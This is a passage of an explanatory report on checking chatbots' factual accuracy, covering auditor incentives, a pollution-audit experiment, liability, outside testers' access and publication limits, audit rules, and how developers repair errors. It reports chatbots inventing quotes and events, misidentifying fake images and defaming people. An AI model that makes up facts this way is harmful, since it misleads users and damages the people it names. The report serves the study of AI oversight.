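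Auditors of chatbots get more attention for bad results than for good ones. When the *Post* found that many voter guides named no congressional district, for example, another outlet reported the omissions as errors. An auditor who wants coverage or a new grant has some reason to choose hard questions and count many kinds of fault. Some auditors resist this incentive, as States United did when it published a round of tests in which it found no factual errors.

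The EBU's members have a more direct interest in the outcome. Chatbots use the broadcasters' journalism to answer news questions, and people who get their news that way may never visit a broadcaster's website. A high failure rate supports the broadcasters' case for more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU partly guarded against bias by grading responses blind, reviewing significant issues a second time and publishing its counts.

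Hiding the chatbot's name prevents a grader from favouring Copilot over Gemini, but the graders knew that a chatbot had written every answer and could still have marked all four too harshly. The broadcasters' interests are therefore less likely to have biased the ranking of the chatbots than the overall figure of 45 per cent. The EBU could have tested whether the graders were too harsh by mixing in answers written by journalists, or by having people from outside broadcasting regrade a sample.

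NewsGuard sells data about false claims and unreliable websites to AI companies. Poor results for chatbots in general help advertise that data, but a poor result for a named company could offend a customer. NewsGuard has usually published only an average score for the chatbots it tests. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that every major chatbot the company has tested repeats false claims, and argues that a ranking would draw attention to the worst performer and away from flaws the whole industry shares. The company may name individual chatbots in future.

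The argument has some merit, since several chatbots have trouble with the same breaking news. But the 2026 voting tests found large differences between products, and an average doesn't help someone choose one of them. It also puts little pressure on any single company, which can assume that its rivals did worse. NewsGuard doesn't discuss its sales to AI companies in this explanation. An average suits a company whose customers may be among those it tests, though that isn't evidence that sales affect its results. As a safeguard, NewsGuard says it has given researchers, on request, false claims and prompts for running their own tests.

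### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visited three times and measured pollutants in the plant's air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

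Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
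- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

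The results for all pollutants together, worked out from the study's estimates, were roughly these:

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore cannot explain the drop.

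About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was statistically significant for water but not for air. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

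Duflo and colleagues changed all the rules at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They doubt that higher pay would have done much without the repeat visits, because an auditor could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. They also warn that the effect might fade over time if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

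### What carries over to AI

The old system in Gujarat most closely resembles a developer choosing and paying an outside firm to test a model. The firm wants to work for the developer again, but the developer may hire another firm next time if the report is severe. By contrast, no AI company pays the EBU's journalists for a favourable result.

If a developer needs a paid audit, for instance because a law requires one, an independent body could assign the auditing firm and pay it from a fund that all developers pay into. A second team could regrade a random fifth of the answers. This would be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a saved answer doesn't change, while a plant's emissions can vary from day to day. The second team would also have to ask its own questions, because the first could grade accurately and still flatter the developer by choosing easy ones.

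In Gujarat, the repeat visits mainly exposed violations that auditors had hidden. When auditors benefit from bad results, as in a chatbot audit that gets attention for a high failure rate, the second team should look just as hard for correct answers that the first marked wrong. In both cases, auditors' pay should depend on how closely their findings match a careful recheck, however many errors they find.

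Other conditions in Gujarat would be harder to copy. The auditors measured specific pollutants against legal limits, whereas nobody has set a maximum error rate for a general-purpose chatbot. The researchers could also assign audit firms to plants at random because there were dozens of firms and hundreds of plants. Only a few companies make leading AI models, and a tester may need months to learn how one company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year when getting to know a client is expensive.

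The experiment also suggests that honest reports may achieve little by themselves, because the plants that cleaned up were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator. If an accurate audit shows that 10 per cent of an AI system's medical answers are wrong, the developer may do nothing unless a customer, court or regulator acts on the finding.

### Checks before harm and liability after it

The economist Steven Shavell set out when to require precautions in advance and when to rely on lawsuits afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two methods on four points, which apply to AI as follows:

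| Question | Which method it favours | For false statements by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company know more about the risk than a regulator does? | Lawsuits, if it does | The developer has the model and the records of its use |
| Could the company pay for all the harm? | Rules, if it couldn't | Google probably could, but a small start-up might not |
| Would the company escape being sued for some of the harm? | Rules, if it would | Many users never learn of an error or lose too little to sue |
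| Which costs less to run? | Usually lawsuits, which arise only after harm | Rules mean testing every model, including accurate ones |

Suppose an extra round of checking would cost a developer $1 million and prevent $5 million of harm to users. If every victim sued and recovered their full losses, the developer would save a net $4 million by checking. If victims recovered only a tenth of their losses overall, skipping the check would save the developer $1 million and cost it $500,000 in damages, so lawsuits alone would leave it with a financial reason not to check.

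A rule requiring the check would solve that problem but create others. The regulator might demand expensive tests of harmless subjects or overlook a weakness that only the developer knew about. Shavell therefore recommends combining rules with lawsuits when neither works well alone. A rule sets a minimum, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies that know of further risks a reason to do more. In a companion model published the same year, he finds that the minimum can be lower than if rules were the only protection.

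The combination works only if meeting the minimum doesn't excuse a company from liability. If it did, Shavell argues, no company would do more than the rule required, even when it knew of a danger the regulator had missed. The Walters ruling is awkward on this view because the judge counted standard industry practice and disclaimers in OpenAI's favour. A developer that had met the industry's standard would have little legal reason to look for errors the standard missed.

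Outside audits can make lawsuits a more effective threat. People who receive a wrong answer may not know it is wrong, and people defamed by a chatbot may not know what it tells others. An auditor who finds a specific false statement and sends it to the developer makes the error visible and gives the company notice, which would matter in a case like Starbuck's. An average score for ten unnamed chatbots does not give any of the companies notice of an error it could correct.

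## Who controls an outside check and what it can see

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR takes no payment for such work, but OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its account of the evaluation before publication. METR understood that they were looking only for confidential details, and it did not change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

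### Five controls

A checker's independence depends on who selects the checker, who sets the questions, who grants access, who can delay or edit publication, and who can end the arrangement. This is how five kinds of checker compare:

| Checker | Who selects it | Who sets the questions | Who grants access | Who can delay or edit publication | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
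| A magazine's own checkers | The magazine | The checkers, within the draft | The writer and the editors | The editors | The magazine |
| A certified fact-checking outlet | Nobody, since it appoints itself | The outlet | Nobody, if the claim and evidence are public | The outlet | The outlet, or funders by withdrawing money |
| A developer's evaluation team | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
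| A tester invited before release | The developer | Usually the tester, within an agreed scope | The developer | Often the developer | Either side |
| An auditor using the public app | Nobody, since it appoints itself | The auditor | The developer, as for any user | The auditor | The auditor, or the developer by closing the account |

An invited tester works outside the company, but the company may control most of the arrangement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits that found many "external" assessments were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of negative results.

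The power to end an outside check can affect the checker's work even if nobody uses it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that outside testers need a developer's cooperation to access its next model, which may discourage them from publishing findings that would annoy the developer. An auditor who uses the public app depends less on that cooperation but can see much less of the system.

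### Meta's fact-checking programme

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016 and later paid them. Its American partners, including PolitiFact, needed IFCN certification. Meta sent them posts that its software or users had flagged, and they could also pick posts themselves. An outlet researched the claim, published an article and rated the post. Meta then labeled the post and showed it to fewer people.

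The fact-checking outlets controlled their verdicts, but Meta decided which outlets took part, how a bad rating affected a post, and which posts were exempt, including those by politicians.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace the fact-checkers' labels with notes written by users. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. They rejected this and pointed out that Meta had decided what to do with the posts they rated. They could still publish on their own websites, but they lost Meta's money and the labels that had put their findings next to the false claims.

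The outlets could not keep the programme going, whether or not Zuckerberg was right about bias. Certification showed that they met the IFCN's standards but did not oblige Meta to work with them.

Meta's partners mostly checked what other people had posted, whereas a tester invited by an AI developer checks the developer's own product. A bad result therefore embarrasses the developer more directly, and the developer can end the arrangement as easily as Meta could.

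### What insiders can see

Suppose a chatbot gives an out-of-date tax rate. An outside auditor can save the answer, open any page it cites, and show that the rate is wrong. Someone inside the company can also find out which model answered, whether it searched the web, what the search returned, and how many other users got the same rate. But the insider normally needs the employer's permission to publish any of this.

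The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar trade-off. Internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders can bring independent methods, specialist expertise and a fresh perspective.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The last column adds how each could help someone checking facts:

| Access | What the tester gets | Possible use in a factual check |
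|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to questions | Finding wrong answers |
| Grey-box | Also some of its workings, such as its written reasoning or the probability of each word | Seeing whether it was guessing |
| White-box | Also its design, its full internal activity and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Running a copy that nobody can change during the test |
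| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, logs and source code | Tracing an error to its source and counting the users affected |

Auditors can do much of a factual audit with black-box access, because the answer itself is what misleads people. Beyond that, they would probably benefit most from a version that stays fixed during the test and a sample of the questions people really ask, but they seldom have either. Brundage and colleagues describe companies updating models in the middle of an evaluation, swapping in weaker versions without notice when their servers are overloaded, and severely limiting how many questions a tester can send.

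Training data is even harder to get. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for instance, records no information on the five largest sources of new human-generated data that OpenAI used to build its model. An outsider who suspects that a false claim came from the training data usually cannot confirm the suspicion.

Testers don't need permission when a developer publishes a model's weights. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 as partnerships with developers. The three without company involvement were all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights that anyone can download, so nobody could have cut off METR's access partway through. For a factual audit, however, a downloaded model is a limited substitute for the app, because it comes without the company's instructions and search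 tool.

### Testers invited before release

Outside testers work with OpenAI in three ways, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some run their own tests, some review OpenAI's methods, and specialists try a model on tasks from their field and report what they find.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, because few of them had the equipment to run their own. It published which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. In this respect OpenAI was more open than magazines, which don't usually tell readers when an editor has overruled a checker.

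By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are public or ready for release. It has also given them versions with fewer safeguards or access to a model's written reasoning when a safety question required it. It offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

The rules on publication are stricter. One contract excerpt that OpenAI has published requires testers to get the company's written approval before they publish anything from their work. Anything they learn from a model that is still unreleased on the planned publication date is confidential. If a tester found that a model invented medical sources and OpenAI then decided not to release it, the tester would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone. Another excerpt is less strict and lets researchers include results from the publicly available version in non-commercial publications.

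OpenAI confirmed much of this in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). It said testers could publish after company review and possible redactions, and that it had the final say on what went into its system cards. It also said it showed testers its summaries of their work before release.

Invited reviewers can still be critical. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material so that METR could review Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. Publishing both versions is a good safeguard, because readers can see whether the criticism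 softened after the company read it. But this case doesn't show that other companies would accept such a review.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This could let outsiders see much of what insiders see. But the paper also reports that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen, and warns that evaluation on the companies' terms may come to seem normal.

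*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and the outside evaluators agree on access before a review begins, and that the evaluators see as much as senior employees who do similar work. This would make it harder for the developer to cut off evaluators who wanted to follow up a worrying result. The paper also warns that an assessment could lose credibility if the developer had too much control over the evaluators' notes and records.

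*Rolling Stone* gave Columbia University's reviewers this kind of access when it handed over the drafts and records behind "A Rape on Campus", and the reviewers published severe findings. But by then the magazine had already published the story and publicly acknowledged doubts about it. An AI developer would have to give evaluators the same access and freedom to publish before a launch, when a bad report could still cost it sales.

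### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who worked for several developers might also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says evaluators are unlikely to leak information, but that supporting them can strain a developer's staff.

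For factual checks, user privacy is probably the best of these reasons. Records of real conversations would show auditors what people ask and which errors they encounter, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and families. A developer could share only the conversations of users who agree, or have auditors work on its premises under supervision.

It could also let an auditor's software examine the records and release only the totals. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a related system from the non-profit OpenMined, designed to protect both sides' confidential material during an evaluation. They have used it only on small systems that were not in public use.

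Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the results of a factual test. Publishing how often a model answers tax questions incorrectly wouldn't help anyone steal it. Brundage and colleagues agree that companies should keep some details secret, but think legitimate reasons don't come close to explaining the gaps in what companies report.

Auditors also need to keep their questions private, since a developer that kept them could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often refuse to guarantee that they won't do this, and recommend that developers promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions and answers without permission.

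### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check developers' claims and practices on safety and security. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, written reasoning, some documents | Most of what the company says |
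| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, any decision or process | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat |

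Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels possibly several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for leading AI systems in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later resembled level 1. METR used an API to test the finished model and a version without guardrails, read the model's reasoning, and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

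Level 2 would be especially useful for checking factual accuracy. The auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the company had tested the same model it released to the public. If an auditor checked OpenAI's hallucination tests this way, someone outside the company would have confirmed the improvements it announces.

Under the proposal, an audit report would state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning. The company could correct factual mistakes in a draft at set points, and the auditor would record the company's objections. Company executives and the board would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted version. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

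This would leave the company some influence over publication, but less than under OpenAI's contracts. The auditor could also tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR once did for an Anthropic report.

Disclosure at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mentioned outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods. Google DeepMind, for example, often referred to third-party assessments without identifying the assessors. Most testers had only the access available to the public. Testers given early access rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days.

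Some of these findings rest on the researchers' own experience, because such a new field sometimes lacks published sources. Many of the researchers also work for organisations that assess AI, which would benefit if companies had to commission more audits. But OpenAI's published excerpts support their description of the contracts, and anyone can check a system card for missing names and methods.

### Auditors without an invitation

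People can test a public app without an invitation, but they must accept the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or any chance to appeal. In informal discussions, the researchers and their colleagues described choosing safer subjects or sharing findings only with close contacts. These accounts don't show how common the problem was, and it is hard to count studies that people were afraid to start.

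Auditors may be banned for testing for some of the most harmful factual errors a chatbot could make. Repeatedly pushing it to spread election falsehoods or accuse a named person of a crime is more likely to break the rules than asking it who the Pope is.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, either by letting universities or non-profits vouch for researchers or by giving suspended researchers a proper way to appeal. According to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, none of the seven developers that Longpre's team assessed offered comprehensive protection.

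Some companies have special access programmes for researchers but decide whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that the Global South is underrepresented among people who evaluate AI's effects on society. This could mean that nobody notices factual errors about places and languages the existing auditors don't know well.

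In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and another group of co-authors turned to how researchers should report the flaws they find. They proposed three changes:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, with agreed rules for the researchers who look for them
- programmes at AI companies that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and legally protect those who submit them
- a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect

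A report of a false statement could use the same form. It would need the question, the answer, the date, the product and model version, the evidence that the answer is wrong, and how often the error recurs.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard legal safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. It covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Adoption is voluntary, so Anthropic may not have made these promises even though it is a HackerOne customer.

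### What the new audit rules cover

Most of the new rules and commitments on outside audits concern severe risks, so they usually won't cover an ordinary factual error, such as a wrong tax rate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, if they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary but helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code lists four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators must have "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define.

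California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot could give thousands of people the wrong voting deadline without coming near either threshold.

In July 2026, Illinois passed a law similar to California's. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Given the similarity, the audits will probably focus on severe risks too.

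The companies' own plans are also about catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many of the commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them, and an outside auditor would have the same difficulty.

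The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the auditors will look at factual accuracy.

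Auditors and developers also focus mostly on severe risks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as evidence about critical capabilities and safety measures. Brundage and colleagues would include some factual errors in their proposed scope, and give false medical information as an example of a harmful failure that developers need to prevent. But when they compared that scope with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents, one of the few entries it excluded was a case of invented citations in a book on machine learning, because the harm was not serious enough.

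A developer could bring factual accuracy into these audits by adding a maximum error rate, such as one for medical answers, to its published safety plan. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The possible fine gives a developer a reason to leave such a limit out.

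## What happens after an error is found

When a newspaper learns that an online article gives the wrong date, it can change the date and add a note about the change, and later readers will see the corrected version. A chatbot's developer can't correct an error this way, because the model writes a new answer to every question. The developer has to change something that shapes future answers, such as the pages the chatbot searches, its instructions or the model itself, and then test whether the error recurs.

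### How rarely newspapers correct their errors

Newspapers rarely correct the errors in their articles. After his accuracy survey, Scott Maier presented a paper on corrections in 2007. As Slate describes it, researchers collected 3,600 local stories from ten American newspapers and asked a person named in each story to report any factual errors. About 69 per cent replied, and they reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, just under 2 per cent. No newspaper had corrected more than 4.2 per cent of its flawed stories.

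Most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title, and Maier took the sources' word that they were errors, so editors may have had good reason to leave some uncorrected. That excuse is weaker for the 130 stories whose sources said they had told the newspaper about the mistake. But complaining made little difference. Only four of those complaints, or 3 per cent, led to a correction, while the newspapers published 19 corrections for the other 1,090 flawed stories, or 1.7 per cent.

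Many sources never complained. Some thought a correction would do little good, and others feared that the newspaper would retaliate, Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. In 2009 *The Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some five years old, and noted that reporters and editors could ignore them with little consequence.

Managers can get a newsroom to publish more corrections. After NPR adopted a stricter policy in 2008, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. A long list of corrections can therefore be a sign of care, and so could a long list of a chatbot's known errors published by its developer.

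Some news organisations "scrub" their websites, deleting a faulty story without explanation. Others leave the error in place, and it ends up in databases, where later writers may copy it, as Poynter (2007) warned. A chatbot that searches the web can now repeat the error too.

### Four ways to repair a chatbot

A developer can choose among several repairs. The times here are rough estimates and include some testing.

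| Repair | How soon it works | Whether it covers rephrased questions | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a source, or rank a good one higher in the chatbot's searches | Hours to days | Yes, if the search still finds the source | Answers to other questions for which that source is a poor one |
| Change the chatbot's instructions | Hours to days | Often, because the model applies an instruction by its meaning | Answers to which the model wrongly applies the instruction |
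| Block a type of answer | Hours to days | Only wordings that the block recognises | Correct answers to the blocked questions |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Often, but only a test can tell | Other knowledge and abilities |

Outsiders can add a source by publishing a web page, but only the company can make the other repairs. Good sources can help a great deal. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judging claims from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Letting them reason for longer added only 0.06. Giving them carefully chosen evidence helped more than reasoning or web search. In ordinary use, though, nobody chooses the evidence for the chatbot, so its search has to find the right page and the model has to rely on that page.

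### Asking before and after a fact-check

In February 2026 Full Fact began testing whether its articles improved chatbots' answers. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT and Grok through the companies' APIs, and asked it again after publication.

Full Fact logged 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. One entry can cover several models, so when Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all mistook a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one, that counted once. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after.

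Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, for example, misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as footage of Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks. But one Gemini model also made up an event in which the commentator Katie Hopkins confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

Some answers improved. All the models that had failed on the Ryanair picture got it right the second time. Grok rejected a fake image of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model corrected its answer about Hopkins. Both cited Full Fact's new articles.

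Other answers remained wrong. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to describe genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

In one case, a new error replaced the old one. Full Fact asked Grok whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly answered no, but its response included an invented remark in which Mamdani accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass". After the fact-check appeared, Grok's response no longer included the remark but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

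Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 60 wrong answers it found. Six of those answers persisted, but Full Fact doesn't say whether it repeated every question, so readers can't tell how many of the other 54 the fact-checks corrected.

An answer can also change by chance, as Full Fact saw when it asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day, or because another outlet debunked the claim. The best evidence that the fact-checks made a difference is that some of the improved answers cited them.

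### The companies' objections

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but that testing through the API did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. It also objected that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. That is a fair objection to using those questions to test whether ChatGPT can recognise a fake picture. But when a model can't open a picture, its answer should make that clear, and ChatGPT instead described a scene from an Egyptian television series as real footage of an Israeli soldier.

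Google said that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models" through the API, a developer channel that most people don't use. Google also said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". Full Fact said it had used the API because it couldn't tell which versions people were getting in the apps.

Google's objection to the models is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. It is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation and which appears in seven of the 33 entries from before publication and two of the six from after. Google's retest is also weak evidence about the original answers, because fact-checks of these claims were online by the time Full Fact got in touch and Google ran it. The retest may show that the website can use a correction once one exists, but someone who asked on the day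 a rumour started would not have had that help.

X did not respond to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

### Changing instructions and blocking answers

Publishing another web page won't fix an error if the right information is already online and the chatbot leaves part of it out. Several chatbots, for instance, gave one answer about free prescriptions for the whole of the UK. A developer could instruct the chatbot in its app to ask which nation the user lives in before answering questions about health services. The instruction would cover many wordings of a question, but the chatbot might also start asking people where they live before telling them the price of a passport, which is the same across the UK. Programmers who use the API would still get the old answer, because the app's instructions don't apply there.

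When an error is dangerous, a company may prefer to give no answer. Google removed some of its health-related AI Overviews after *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that they gave misleading information. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), summaries for searches about liver blood tests gave "masses of numbers" without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease might wrongly conclude that their results were normal and put off seeing a doctor. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* explains that other summaries told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which is often the opposite of what doctors advise.

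Google then stopped showing summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar question about liver function tests. But a reworded search, "lft reference range", still produced one, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Several hours later, reworded searches no longer gave summaries either, though Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search (Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*). Google may have widened the block, but it declined to comment on individual removals.

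Google said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. The company said it worked on "broad improvements" where a summary missed context. It kept summaries on cancer and mental health because they linked to well-known, reputable sources.

Google could be right that many of the individual claims were accurate, but it didn't identify them in its statement. It also didn't answer the complaint about the liver tests there. The summaries were criticized for leaving out what a patient needed to interpret the numbers, so a grader who checked only the numbers would have passed the summaries.

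A search engine that blocks an answer can still show the ordinary links, but a chatbot that does the same may leave the user with nothing. A company can also withdraw a whole model, as Google did with Gemma 3 after it made up information about a lawmaker, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations*. People who had already downloaded Gemma's published weights could go on using the model.

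### Editing a fact inside a model

A model's weights also hold facts it learned in training. Researchers have developed "knowledge editing", which tries to replace one fact by changing a small part of the weights, without retraining the whole model. They judge an edit by asking the model several kinds of question. In an example from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), the edit changes the answer to "Which fictional universe does Superman belong to?" The edited model should give the new answer to that question and to a rewording of it, such as "In which fictional universe does Superman exist?", but should give its old answer to an unrelated question about baseball.

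Even an edit that passes all these tests can fail on questions that follow from the new fact. If an edit changes a model's answer about who the US president is, its answer about the president's spouse should change too. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found that existing methods did considerably better on the edited facts than on such related questions. A model may therefore need a separate correction about the spouse, which a person who learns that there is a new president wouldn't need.

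Editing can also damage the rest of the model. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) measured this in two fairly small models from Meta, with edits in biology, history, economics and physics. In one series of tests, the larger model answered about 63 per cent of questions outside the edited area correctly after ten physics edits, but only 25 per cent after 100. Its score held steady after 100 edits in each of the other subjects. The smaller model's score fell similarly in biology and physics. A developer who tested an editing method only on history would have missed this damage.

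The damage depends partly on the method. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that two existing methods made a model noticeably worse at writing code and answering difficult science questions, while its new method kept performance stable. The model's predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse as edits rose from 200 to 1,000, and more so with the older methods. The new method's designers made this comparison themselves, but it suggests that serious side effects are avoidable.

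These experiments used a few hundred or a few thousand edits, but a popular chatbot could need corrections on far more subjects, many of them repeatedly. For a tax rate that changes every year, it makes more sense to train the model to look up the current figure. Retraining can teach this, unlike editing single facts, but users have to wait for the next version.

### From a user's complaint to a release test

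Developers keep finding errors after release, partly because users report them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that, on prompts from conversations users had flagged, the new model's individual claims were 33 per cent less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were 18 per cent less likely to contain any error.

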